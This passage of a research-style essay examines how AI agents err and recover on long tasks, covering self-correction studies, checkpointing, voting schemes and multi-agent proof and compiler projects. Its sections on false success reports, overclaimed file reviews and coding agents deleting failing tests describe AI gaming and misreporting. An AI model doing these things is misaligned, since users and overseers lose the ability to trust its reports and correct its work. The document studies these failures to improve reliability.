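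Repeated attempts provide some stronger evidence. An outage or an unlucky slip should ruin only some attempts, while an agent that lacks the necessary judgement should fail nearly every time. In APEX-Accounting, the best model completed 21.5% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, while no model completed more than 2.6% of them every time. Luck therefore made a large difference on the tasks that the best model could do. But that model failed the other 78.5% in all eight attempts, which bad luck alone would rarely cause unless its chance of success was very low. Some of those tasks may have been beyond its skill. Others may have had a fixed obstacle, such as an ambiguous instruction that misled it the same way each time, which would also be friction. Rerunning the same tasks with clearer instructions would distinguish the two.

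## When can an agent notice and repair its own errors?

A small slip ruined GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment only because the agent didn't notice and repair it. On a task of several hundred steps, an agent will almost certainly make some mistakes, so its success depends on how many it repairs.

Let e be the chance of an error at each step, and c the recovery rate, the share of errors that the agent finds and repairs in time. The chance of a fatal error at each step then falls from e to e × (1 − c). If e is 1%, the chance of finishing 500 steps is:

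| Recovery rate | Fatal errors per step | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 8% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 37% |
| 95% | 0.05% | 78% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 95% |

Going from 95% to 99% recovery cuts fatal errors to a fifth, which is as good as making the agent five times less error-prone.

The calculation assumes that repairs take no extra steps, add no errors, and work equally well on all errors. Each assumption makes the agent look more reliable than it is. Suppose the agent recovers from 95% of errors, but each repair takes 20 steps, during which it makes errors at its usual rate. The 500-step task then takes about 620 steps on average, and the success rate falls from 78% to about 73%. If a repair took 100 steps, the agent would make one new error per repair on average, so new work would arrive as fast as the agent finished it, as happened with Rudolph and Repenning's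 overloaded teams.

An agent can do more harm by "correcting" something that was right. If it does this once in a thousand steps, and each such change ruins the run, the success rate falls from 78% to 47%. If one error in ten is impossible to find, the success rate can't exceed 61%, even if the agent repairs all the others.

### Four stages of recovery

Suppose the accounts agent records a vendor's payment terms as 30 days when they are 60. To recover, it first has to notice that something is wrong, perhaps because a payment date looks odd. Then it has to find the cause, since correcting that one date would leave the wrong terms in place. It also has to correct every entry that relied on those terms. Finally, it has to resume work without skipping or repeating an invoice.

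If the agent succeeded at each stage 90% of the time, it would recover from 66% of its errors. To recover from 95%, it would need to succeed at each stage nearly 99% of the time.

Each stage can fail for its own reasons. The accounting system may give no sign of the error. By the time the agent notices, the contract with the right terms may have dropped out of its context window, and the agent may already have paid the vendor. When it resumes, its own record of the failed work may mislead it.

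### Errors that announce themselves

An agent can easily notice an error when a program reports it. Snorkel AI's *Coding agents don’t need to be perfect, they need to recover* (2026) examines 1,805 coding runs by eight models, using a language model to find and label about 4,000 errors. Successful runs averaged 2.09 errors and failed runs 2.71, not a big difference, but the agents recovered from 95.0% of the errors in successful runs and 73.5% of those in failed ones. This left an average of about 0.1 unrepaired errors per successful run and about 0.7 per failed run.

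Snorkel AI concludes that recovering from errors, rather than avoiding them, separates successful runs from failed ones. This is partly true by definition, since runs often fail because of an unrepaired error. The error labels probably also miss many silent errors, because a model reading the record most easily finds errors that left a message.

An error message helps an agent notice an error, but the agent may still be unable to repair it. Mistakes in entering commands made up 37% of all errors, and the agents recovered from 85% of these mistakes. They also recovered every time a software package needed other packages that the system couldn't supply. But they recovered only 16% of the time when the system couldn't find a network address. The error message in that case is also clear, but an agent often can't repair a network from inside its own workspace.

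Without an error message, a model has to doubt work that looks fine. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) examined how four small models that had not been trained as assistants corrected themselves while reasoning. Of 70 corrections, 65 came after the model ran into something openly wrong, such as a contradiction or a failed check, and only five began with doubt alone.

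### The same error in someone else's words

A model that doesn't correct its own error may lack the knowledge to do so, or may have the knowledge but not use it. To separate these explanations, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, put the same error, such as 1 + 1 = 3, in the user's message in one version and in the model's own unfinished answer in the other. The model then continued from the unfinished answer. The problems ranged from trivial questions to multi-step mathematics.

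The difference gives the model's blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (success after its own error ÷ success after the user's error)

A model's blind spot measures how much less often it recovers from its own errors than from a user's. For example, a model that reached the right answer after 80% of the user's errors and 28% of its own would have a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 openly available models without trained reasoning was 64.5%, so these models often had the knowledge to correct their errors but didn't use it. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. In real work, nobody knows where the errors are, so "Wait" would also follow correct answers and might prompt needless changes.

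Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which rarely show anyone making a mistake and then correcting it. Words such as "wait" and "however" were almost absent from the data used to train ordinary assistants but common in data written by reasoning models. Training a model on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

However, most of these errors were planted, and models' natural errors were much harder to fix. Tsui took errors that models had made and left in their answers and presented them as someone else's, and the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Having a model review its work as if someone else had written it would therefore leave most of these errors in place.

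Earlier research had separated finding an error from correcting it. Google Research's *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?* describes a paper that tested each skill. According to its title, that paper found that language models can't find reasoning errors but can correct them. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Aviral Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach language models to correct themselves.

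Noticing errors and repairing them don't always go together. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), which tested older models, a Claude model detected 10.1% of its errors but corrected 29.1%. A model can correct an error by solving the problem again, without knowing what was wrong with its first answer. Several rounds of this raised the share of errors corrected to 60.8%. The most accurate model, from DeepSeek, corrected the smallest share of its errors (16.7%), perhaps because the few errors a strong model makes are the hard ones.

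Redoing the work is a sensible way to repair a mathematics answer, because the agent doesn't need to notice the error or find its cause. But if an accounts agent redid a batch of payments, it would pay everyone twice.

### Taking over a failed run

Researchers can test repair in realistic work by starting an agent in the middle of a failure. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) collected runs in which a weak model, gpt-4o-mini, had failed at command-line tasks. Five stronger models then took over from the state it had left. They succeeded 11.2% of the time on average, compared with 26.3% from a clean start on the original benchmark. Some of that drop may be because the tasks gpt-4o-mini failed are likely to be harder than average.

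A comparison within the experiment avoids this problem. Some agents received only the altered files and settings, others also received a summary of the earlier actions, and others received the full list. The more they received about the failed attempt, the worse they did. Here the history misled agents more than it helped them, although an agent might need it to find the cause. Models in the running-sum experiment similarly did worse when they could see their own errors.

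The models also ranked differently at recovery than from a clean start. Claude 4 Sonnet fell from first to third, while GPT-5, which scored only 20.2% from a clean start, came first. This suggests that recovery is partly a separate skill, though five models are too few to say much about how separate it is.

Those agents inherited another model's mistakes, whereas *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on their own mistakes. The researchers built long desktop tasks in which work in one application feeds into the next, and recorded the correct value at every step. Six agents attempted the tasks, and the researchers located the step where each of 619 failed runs went wrong. They repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes so that only one error remained, then restored the computer to its state at that step or 5 to 25 steps later. The agent that had made the error continued from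 there, with no warning about it, for up to 100 more steps.

In one run, a user asked Kimi K3 for his usual order from Sweetgreen, a salad chain. The agent failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on. The error became clear only at step 43, when the agent falsely reported that it had finished.

An error typically became visible 17 steps after the agent made it. In 60% of the runs where an error became visible at all, it did so only at the last step. More than half of these errors came from bad plans or from misreading the situation, such as choosing records from the wrong year, and few were slips like a misplaced click.

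The agents rarely recovered. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed errors most often, at 44.0%, when it took over five steps after the error. GPT 5.5 completed the most tasks, at 25.5%, when it took over 20 steps after the error, counting a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeded. Agents that did well from a clean start did not always notice errors. Kimi K3 could complete 66.9% of the simpler tasks used to build the long ones, but it noticed at most 18.5% of its own inherited errors.

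Noticing an error also helped surprisingly little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent noticed the problem and 12.2% when it didn't. Hu and colleagues report that agents often identified a problem but left the affected data unchanged or repaired only some of the consequences. The true difference may be larger, because they counted an agent as noticing only if it said so in its first three pieces of reasoning after taking over. They counted an agent that noticed and fixed the problem later as not noticing.

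These percentages don't measure the recovery rate c, because the researchers started from failed runs and so left out every error that an agent had repaired well enough to succeed. An agent that fixes 95% of its errors could still do badly on the remaining 5%. The experiment shows how agents handle errors they have already missed once. Newer models have since overtaken the ones tested.

An error's cause may be harder to find once the agent can no longer see the evidence. Each agent could see only the last 20 screenshots, so an agent that took control 25 steps after an error could not see the screen where it happened. When the takeover point moved from 20 to 25 steps after the error, GPT 5.5 noticed more errors (21.0%, up from 16.2%) but completed fewer tasks (18.9%, down from 25.5%). Hu and colleagues suggest that as an error spreads, its symptoms become clearer while its origin disappears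 from view. This is plausible, but the two figures come from different sets of runs, and the pattern didn't hold for every agent.

Training can improve recovery. Hu and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, hints about errors in failed runs until it completed the task, with help from a stronger model where necessary. They then removed the hints and trained the small model on about 8,600 of these recoveries. The share of errors it noticed rose from 19.9% to 35.2%. Training on successful runs of the same tasks raised it only to 23.6%, so most of the gain came from the recovery examples. Complete recovery remained rare, rising from 0.2% to 1.9%. When the model started the simpler tasks from scratch, its success rate rose from 9.2% to 24.5%, perhaps because it also caught more of its new errors.

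### Damage that can't be undone

An agent can reverse a wrong ledger entry by posting a correction. It can't undo a sent payment on its own. The company can ask the vendor for the money back, but the vendor may refuse. If the agent emails a confidential figure to the wrong person, no one can undo the disclosure.

The difference matters because errors often surface late. Suppose the accounts agent pays each invoice ten steps after reading it. If a misread amount surfaces 17 steps later, as errors typically did in the desktop experiment, the agent has already paid. If the agent instead waited until the end of the month to pay, the mistake would be easy to fix.

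Software can reverse some kinds of damage automatically. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and its working environment together, so the agent can return to an earlier state while keeping what it learned from the failed attempt. This improved success on long engineering tasks. It works only in an environment the software controls, so it can restore a deleted file but not recall a payment. An agent has to catch a wrong payment before sending it, when there may be little to show that anything is wrong.

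### Reporting success after failing

Someone else can repair an agent's failure if the agent reports it honestly. A false report of success removes that chance, and later work may depend on something that was never done. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, the software trainer Jason Gorman (2026) calls this "silent failing". He suspects it explains many stories of agents working unaided for days, though he offers no data of his own.

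In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with records of what the agents had done. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. Among the false claims that agents admitted to after a user objected, overstated success was the most common. Users needed an average of 4.3 further messages to clear up such a problem.

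One user complained that tables were missing from a database. The agent added code to create them and, without checking that it worked, said the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The new code skipped every instruction it was supposed to carry out because each one began with a comment.

Agents also exaggerate how much they have read. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening it. In 80.4% of those incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. Claude Fable 5 was the most thorough, reading something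 from every file in 47% of its runs, but it claimed a complete review in 73.6% of its other runs.

False claims of a complete review can hide real problems. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that made such claims missed them about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The agents probably missed the defects because they skipped some of the reading, but their false claims gave the user no reason to look again.

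Agents also often falsely report success in customer service tasks. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed conversations from a benchmark that checks the final state of a company's database. In airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in 45% to 48% of the failures. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose reasoning tended to justify the claim instead of checking it. An agent that writes out its reasoning may therefore still not check its results.

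Language models were poor at catching agents' false claims of success. Advani had five models judge whether the agent had succeeded, and measured how often they rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one. Guessing would give 50%, and the best result was 64%. The judges tended to trust confident closing messages. A simple program that learned from word patterns reached about 83%, although it would need new examples for each type of work.

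Yang and colleagues had much better results with a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. They had it compare each claim in a report with the record of the agent's actions, using a list of common kinds of false claim. It scored 93% on a measure that weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally, and about 80% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The experiments differ too much to show how much of the improvement came from the newer model. This method also can't reveal errors that the record doesn't show.

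### Does a second model help?

A second model can catch some errors that an agent can't see in its own work, but it may have the same blind spots. Suppose it misses a quarter of the agent's errors for the same reason the agent does. Adding more such checkers can't then raise the recovery rate above 75%, and success in the 500-step example would be at most 29%.

Language models make many of the same errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models provided only about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent models would all have been wrong on fewer than one.

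A checker from another company may still share the agent's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, which favours a checker from elsewhere, but that more accurate models also share more errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Both may be right about their own kind of task, since the 2025 study's main analysis used multiple-choice questions and the 2026 study compared preferences between answers.

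In one experiment, a different model found some errors that the original model had missed. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, had models review 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that were written by Claude Opus 4.6 and contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from using two different models. Some records of the same-model reviews were also incomplete.

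The information a checker has may matter more than which model it is. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested model judges with and without the material that an answer was supposed to follow. At finding errors in answers based on documents, the most capable judge did worse without the documents than a cheaper one did with them.

In one experiment, a model's first answers met 84% of the constraints they were given. After the model revised them using feedback from a judge that hadn't seen the task, they met only 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the figure from 84% to 87%, and giving it an accurate list of the failed constraints raised it to 90%. A badly informed checker can be worse than none, because the agent changes things that were right.

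In the accounts agent's case, a second model that reads only the ledger may find sums that don't add up, but it can't tell that a vendor's terms are wrong. If it can also read the contract, it has a good chance of finding the error, even if it is another copy of the agent's own model. A program that compares the ledger with the bank's records doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but it finds only the kinds of error that someone thought to test for. The agent must also be unable to alter the test, because coding agents sometimes delete tests that fail, as Gorman notes.

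An agent may also be less likely to claim success falsely when a person or program can see the result. In the telecom tasks that Advani studied, the simulated customer could check the result independently, and only 3% of failures ended in a false claim of success. Advani does not claim that the check caused this low rate, because only the telecom tasks had such a check and they may differ from the airline and retail tasks in other ways.

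## How can long work be organised so that small errors do not accumulate?

An agent that catches an error still has to redo some of its work. How much it redoes depends on where it can restart.

### Checkpoints

Suppose a task takes 500 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and the agent notices every error at once. If it starts over after each error, it will need about 15,000 steps on average. If it saves its work every 50 steps and returns to the last save after each error, it will need about 650.

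The saving is large because long stretches without an error are so rare. An attempt at 500 correct steps in a row succeeds 0.7% of the time, while an attempt at 50 succeeds 61% of the time. If e is the chance of error at each step, the average number of steps it takes to get n right in a row is

((1 − e)⁻ⁿ − 1) ÷ e

This grows exponentially with n. It is about 65 for 50 steps, so ten such stretches take about 650.

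A checkpoint is a saved state that something has checked, and checking costs effort too. If each save costs as much as five steps, the totals are:

| Steps between checkpoints | Average steps of work | Including the cost of saving |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (none until the end) | 15,120 | 15,125 |
| 100 | 866 | 891 |
| 50 | 653 | 703 |
| 25 | 571 | 671 |
| 10 | 529 | 779 |
| 1 | 505 | 3,005 |

Saving after every step is wasteful, but any interval between 10 and 100 steps works well.

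Going back to the latest checkpoint doesn't remove a silent error that was already there when the checkpoint was saved. In the desktop experiment by Hu and colleagues, an error typically took 17 steps to become visible. If every error took that long and the agent saved every 50 steps, a third of errors would already be in the latest checkpoint when the agent noticed them. If it saved every 10 steps, all of them would be. The agent could then redo the same stretch repeatedly without getting rid of the error. It needs to keep older checkpoints as well, and the more often it saves, the more of them it has to keep.

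Older checkpoints don't help if nobody notices the error, so the only protection is to check the work before saving it. For example, comparing the number of invoices processed with the number received would reveal a skipped invoice but not a misread date.

Programmers save working versions of their code as they go, and Anthropic has built this habit into its harnesses. The company's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, describes how Claude Opus 4.5 failed to build a copy of the claude.ai website over many context windows. Sometimes Claude tried to build everything at once and ran out of context with a feature half finished, so in the next session it had to guess what had happened. At other times, it saw in a later session that much of the site existed and declared the job done.

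In the improved harness, the first session writes a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing, and starts a progress file. Each later session makes a limited amount of progress, leaves the code in working order and records what it did. The list shows how much is left, and the working code is the checkpoint. Khanal and colleagues found that notes can do harm when a model rereads them at every step, but in this harness, each session needs them mainly at the start.

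### Voting on every step

Checkpoints are useful only if something detects the error, but voting can correct errors that nobody has detected. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann studied how a machine can work reliably when its parts sometimes fail at random. The simplest method is to do each step three times and take the majority answer. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, two or more of the three are wrong only about 0.03% of the time. An agent's chance of getting 500 steps right would rise from 0.7% to 86%, but it would have to do three times as much work.

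The part that counts the votes can also fail, so von Neumann avoided relying on just one counter. He replaced each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal, and put many unreliable voters at every stage. The bundle would carry the right signal even though some of its wires would be wrong at any given time. He showed that larger bundles could make the machine's errors as rare as its designer wanted, if the parts failed independently and at a rate below a certain threshold.

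The votes have to take place throughout the work. A single vote at the end of three complete 500-step runs would achieve almost nothing, because all three runs would probably be wrong.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied voting to language models. Their system, MAKER, solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg for temporary storage. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, leading models solved the puzzle reliably with up to five or six disks (31 or 63 moves) but failed almost completely with more. MAKER solved it with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, and made no mistakes.

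MAKER gives each move to a separate call to a model. The call receives a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. It returns the next move and the new position, which MAKER passes to the next call. The call leaves out the rest of the history, so a long record of the model's own mistakes can't mislead it. A wrong position would still carry into every later call, so the vote covers the new position as well as the move.

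For each move, MAKER keeps asking the model until one answer is three votes ahead of every other. When the answers agree, three are enough. Disputed moves get more, and one of them took 18 rounds. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

where k is the lead it needs. At 99% accuracy, a lead of three picks the wrong answer about once in a million votes. This is still not good enough, since a million moves would all be right only about a third of the time. A lead of four would raise that to 99%. The model that Meyerson and colleagues used, GPT-4.1 mini, usually made an error only about once in a thousand answers, so a lead of three was enough.

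The cost grows only a little faster than the number of moves, because the lead required grows with the logarithm of that number. At 99% accuracy on each move, a 95% chance of completing the whole task requires a lead of three votes for a thousand moves, four for a million and six for a billion. The model also doesn't have to be very capable. Using GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't reason before answering, saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models the researchers considered.

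All this depends on splitting the task into very small steps. Answers count as votes for the same result only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. By the paper's formula, giving each call 500 moves instead of one would multiply the cost by more than 100 at 99% accuracy per move.

Voting also depends on errors being independent. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time at one position. Voting until one answer leads by three then picks the wrong answer 77% of the time, and requiring a larger lead makes this more likely. A single position like that among the million would probably ruin the run.

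When Meyerson and colleagues accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two answers to a move were both wrong far more often than chance would explain. The model seemed to keep generating text after its reasoning had become confused, and about 10% of its longest answers were wrong. MAKER therefore discards any answer that is over 750 tokens or in the wrong format and generates a new one. This made double errors rarer, although a few moves still had unusually high error rates for no apparent reason.

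The puzzle suits this method about as well as any task could. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, every move has one right answer, and the current position contains everything the model needs to know about the past. They acknowledge that a short program could solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether models can carry out a very long plan.

Some office work is similar. For example, three model calls could each read the total on an invoice, and their answers would either match or not. Tracing a £300 discrepancy is different, because nobody knows the steps in advance and two good investigators might take different routes. Voting could also fail on an ambiguous contract, which might mislead every voter in the same way. Meyerson and colleagues say it is not yet clear which tasks are hard to split up. They have also tried letting agents vote on how to divide a problem, with promising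 early results on multiplying large numbers.

### Surviving a crash

When a task lasts for days, the software can fail even if the model makes no mistakes. Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, gives the example of an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. Meanwhile, its process may restart, a call to a supplier may fail, or a message may arrive late, twice or not at all.

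Durable execution is a way of programming an agent so that it can carry on after a crash. The system records the result of each step that involves the outside world. After a crash, the program runs again from the start but uses the recorded results instead of repeating those steps, until it gets back to where it was. For example, an agent that crashes after collecting quotes, while waiting for approval, doesn't have to ask for them again.

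Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that kept this record, the harness and the agent's workspace in one container, a sealed-off environment for running software. If the container failed, the whole session was lost. The new design keeps the record outside both the harness and the workspace. If the harness crashes, a new one reads the record and resumes from the last event. If the workspace fails, the model gets an error message, as it would from any broken tool, and can request a new workspace.

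However, as Prakash puts it, "Durable is not the same as correct". Suppose the agent places an order and crashes before the system records the reply. The record contains no order, so the restarted agent places a second one. The system can't prevent this on its own, because it can't tell an order that was never sent from one whose confirmation was lost. The usual solution is to give each order a unique number, so that the supplier's computer can ignore a repeat. Engineers call an operation idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Many operations aren't idempotent, including emailing a supplier that has no system for ignoring repeats.

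The record can also go out of date. If the manager approves a price on Monday and the agent restarts on Thursday, it still has Monday's quote, even if the supplier has since raised the price. The agent should look up the price again just before ordering. And if the model chose an unreliable supplier, durable execution will preserve that choice too.

### Ordering the aim and leaving the means open

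To record what is needed to recover from a crash, someone has to foresee the crash. Clausewitz thought that much of the friction in war could not be foreseen, so his remedies focused on preparing people, ideally through experience of war. An army at peace could get part of the benefit from exercises that included deliberate friction, so that officers practised their judgement and nobody met these difficulties for the first time in battle. It could also bring in officers from countries that had recently fought. The closest equivalent for an agent is probably training on runs that went wrong, which helped the small model in Hu and colleagues' study notice more of its errors.

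Helmuth von Moltke, who led the Prussian general staff from 1857 to 1888, based his way of giving orders on similar ideas. He held that no plan could extend with certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Commanders should therefore specify the aim and anything subordinates couldn't decide for themselves, and leave the means to them, an approach armies now call mission command.

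In *The Art of Action* (2011), the historian and management consultant Stephen Bungay describes three gaps that friction creates in businesses. Leaders know less than they would like to, people do something other than what leaders want, and actions have unintended effects. Organisations tend to respond with more reports, more detailed instructions and tighter controls, which slow everyone down and widen the gaps. Bungay recommends telling people what to achieve and why, having them explain back how they mean to do it, and then letting them adapt.

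Anthropic has used a very similar arrangement in a harness for building whole applications, although its account doesn't mention Moltke or Clausewitz. A planning agent expands a request of one to four sentences into a product description. The harness's developer told this agent to leave out detailed technical instructions, because a mistake in those would spread to everything built on them. Before each stage of the work, the coding agent proposes what it will build and how to test it, and an evaluating agent reviews the proposal until they agree. This resembles Bungay's explaining back. The evaluating agent then tries out the program as a user would and returns work that falls short.

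The developer asked for a tool for making video games, once from a single agent and once from the full team. The single agent's tool looked reasonable, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The team's tool produced playable games but cost more than 20 times as much. This was only one comparison, and the team also had more planning, more checking and a bigger budget, so it doesn't show that leaving the method open caused the improvement. The evaluating agent also needed a lot of adjustment. At first it would find a real fault, decide that it didn't matter, and approve the work.

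Some of this organisation soon became unnecessary. The developer had divided the work into stages for Claude Opus 4.5, but Opus 4.6 could build for over two hours without them, so the evaluating agent checked its work only at the end. That check was still useful. In a music program that Opus 4.6 built, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. A harness that suited an older model may slow down a newer one, which is itself a kind of internal friction. The developer first tried removing many parts of the harness at once, which made the results worse, and then removed them one at a time to find out which still helped.

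Moltke also knew the risk of leaving the means open. In August 1870 one of his army commanders, Karl von Steinmetz, marched his troops across the path of another Prussian army and helped start a battle at Spicheren that Moltke had not planned. Moltke's system needed subordinates with good judgement who understood his aims. An agent told only to make the ledger balance can do so by posting a false adjustment. If the company leaves the method to the agent, it has to state the real aim, which is to explain every discrepancy, and forbid any adjustment without a supporting document.

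### Slack, and plans that change

A plan should also leave room for unplanned work. In the example with a checkpoint every 50 steps, the plan has 500 steps, but a run takes about 650 on average. A budget of 650 steps would run out in nearly half of all runs, and the agent would need about 810 to finish 95% of the time. Sharing a budget across tasks reduces the slack required, because a short run can leave steps for a long one. Ten such tasks with a shared budget would need only about 700 steps each.

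A model may also work worse if it thinks it is running out of context. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished its work too early as it approached what it took to be its context limit. Starting a fresh session with a written handover solved this, and the problem disappeared with Opus 4.5. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that agents broke more rules under pressure. But an agent with no sense of time can waste any extra time it gets. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, says that Claude will run tests for hours instead of making progress, so he added an option to run only 1% or 10% of them.

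People can check a fixed plan before the work starts, and many agents can follow it without consulting each other, as MAKER's agents do. A fixed plan works when the steps are known and the surroundings stay the same. Otherwise the agents have to revise the plan as they learn more.

Anthropic's agents constantly revised their plan in August 2026 while writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that, on the fifth morning, the shared plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of one major part, but the agents finished it that evening. The night before, an agent had looked into a lemma that another agent expected to take days. It found that the proof relied on a result the project had rated at months, and began looking for a shortcut. With a fixed schedule, some agents would have waited for work that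 was already finished, and others would have been stuck on work far harder than planned.

Every revision has to reach everyone it affects, though, and this gets harder as the team grows.

### A compiler and a theorem

Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. No agent was in charge. Each agent claimed a task by writing a file, worked on it, merged the result into the shared code and started again in a fresh session. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux, at a cost of just under $20,000.

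Carlini spent most of his effort on tests. The agents solved whatever problem the tests set, so the tests had to be "nearly perfect". While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could take a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was one huge test, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes.

To divide the work again, Carlini wrote a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler he could trust, and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault had to involve that selection, so different agents could look for different bugs. A reliable reference to compare with may therefore make it possible to divide a task that doesn't split cleanly. In Carlini's test, though, some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked separately.

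Errors still accumulated in the compiler. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones. Carlini had the system test every change and reject any that broke existing code, but he still could not remove several of the compiler's limitations because new features and fixes kept breaking other parts of it.

The agents working on Fermat's Last Theorem had a much stronger check. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof, 129 pages long, in 1995. The agents had to rewrite a version of it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, including the many that mathematicians leave out.

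According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) notes that they also duplicated each other's work. Anthropic then moved the project to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. It keeps a map of all the statements to prove and how they depend on each other, so any agent can see what is ready to work on. Dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days, with occasional advice on priorities from a researcher. The proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,511 intermediate theorems.

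Lean helps explain how a proof this long could succeed. It rejects a wrong proof at once with an error message, so the error doesn't go unnoticed. Each accepted theorem is then a checkpoint, because later work can't damage it the way it can damage a feature of the compiler. Without such a check, if each proof had a 99.99% chance of being right, the chance that all 29,511 were right would have been about 5%.

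Yet the failed attempts had used Lean too. A machine check can stop errors from spreading, but the project also needed the shared map so that the team could see who should do what next.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment in which 1,000 agents running an early version of Fable 5.2 proved the theorem again without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. One agent led and the other 999 helped. They used a general-purpose database to claim tasks and share notes, and submitted each proof to a shared store of code, where a program graded it. The run took 28.7 hours and used a third as many output tokens as the earlier one, and the resulting proof was one-seventh as long.

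The instructions were rather like Moltke's. The agents received 60 statements to prove, from early milestones to the theorem itself, with a one-sentence sketch of the approach and no advice on how to organise themselves beyond the roles of leader and helper. These roles may have mattered. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools with clear inputs and outputs, but struggle when they interact as equals without a clear hierarchy.

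The second run doesn't show how much the specialised platform had helped, because the model was newer and the team far larger. The agents also started with 47 lemmas from the first proof and a problem already divided into 60 parts. During the preparations, when Anthropic ran 100 agents on a single shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. Giving each agent its own virtual machine avoided this.

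Lean's checking program can also be faulty, like von Neumann's unreliable vote counters. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in Lean that let a very short, bogus proof of the theorem pass. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Anthropic had two independent programs recheck its own proof, which applies the same remedy, redundancy, to the checker.

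Lean also doesn't check whether a statement is the right one to prove. An agent could spend days on a lemma that was false as written, or prove one that was true but useless. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and caught several false ones early. For the theorem itself, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, mathematicians' main shared library of Lean proofs.

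The accounts agent has no such library. A program can confirm that the ledger matches the bank's records, so that part of the work could safely run to thousands of steps. But nobody has defined, in a form a computer can check, what it means for every vendor's terms to be right. That part of the work is more like the compiler, where every error the tests missed stayed in the code.

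## How should an evaluation test an agent under friction?

A 90% success rate on month-end reconciliations doesn't show how an agent fails. The agent might fail every time a vendor bills in a foreign currency and at no other time, or it might have a one-in-ten chance of failing in any month. A company could work around the first problem by handling foreign vendors itself, but it has no such workaround for the second. The success rate also doesn't show whether the agent made no errors in the months it completed or repaired a dozen in each.

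### Succeeding every time

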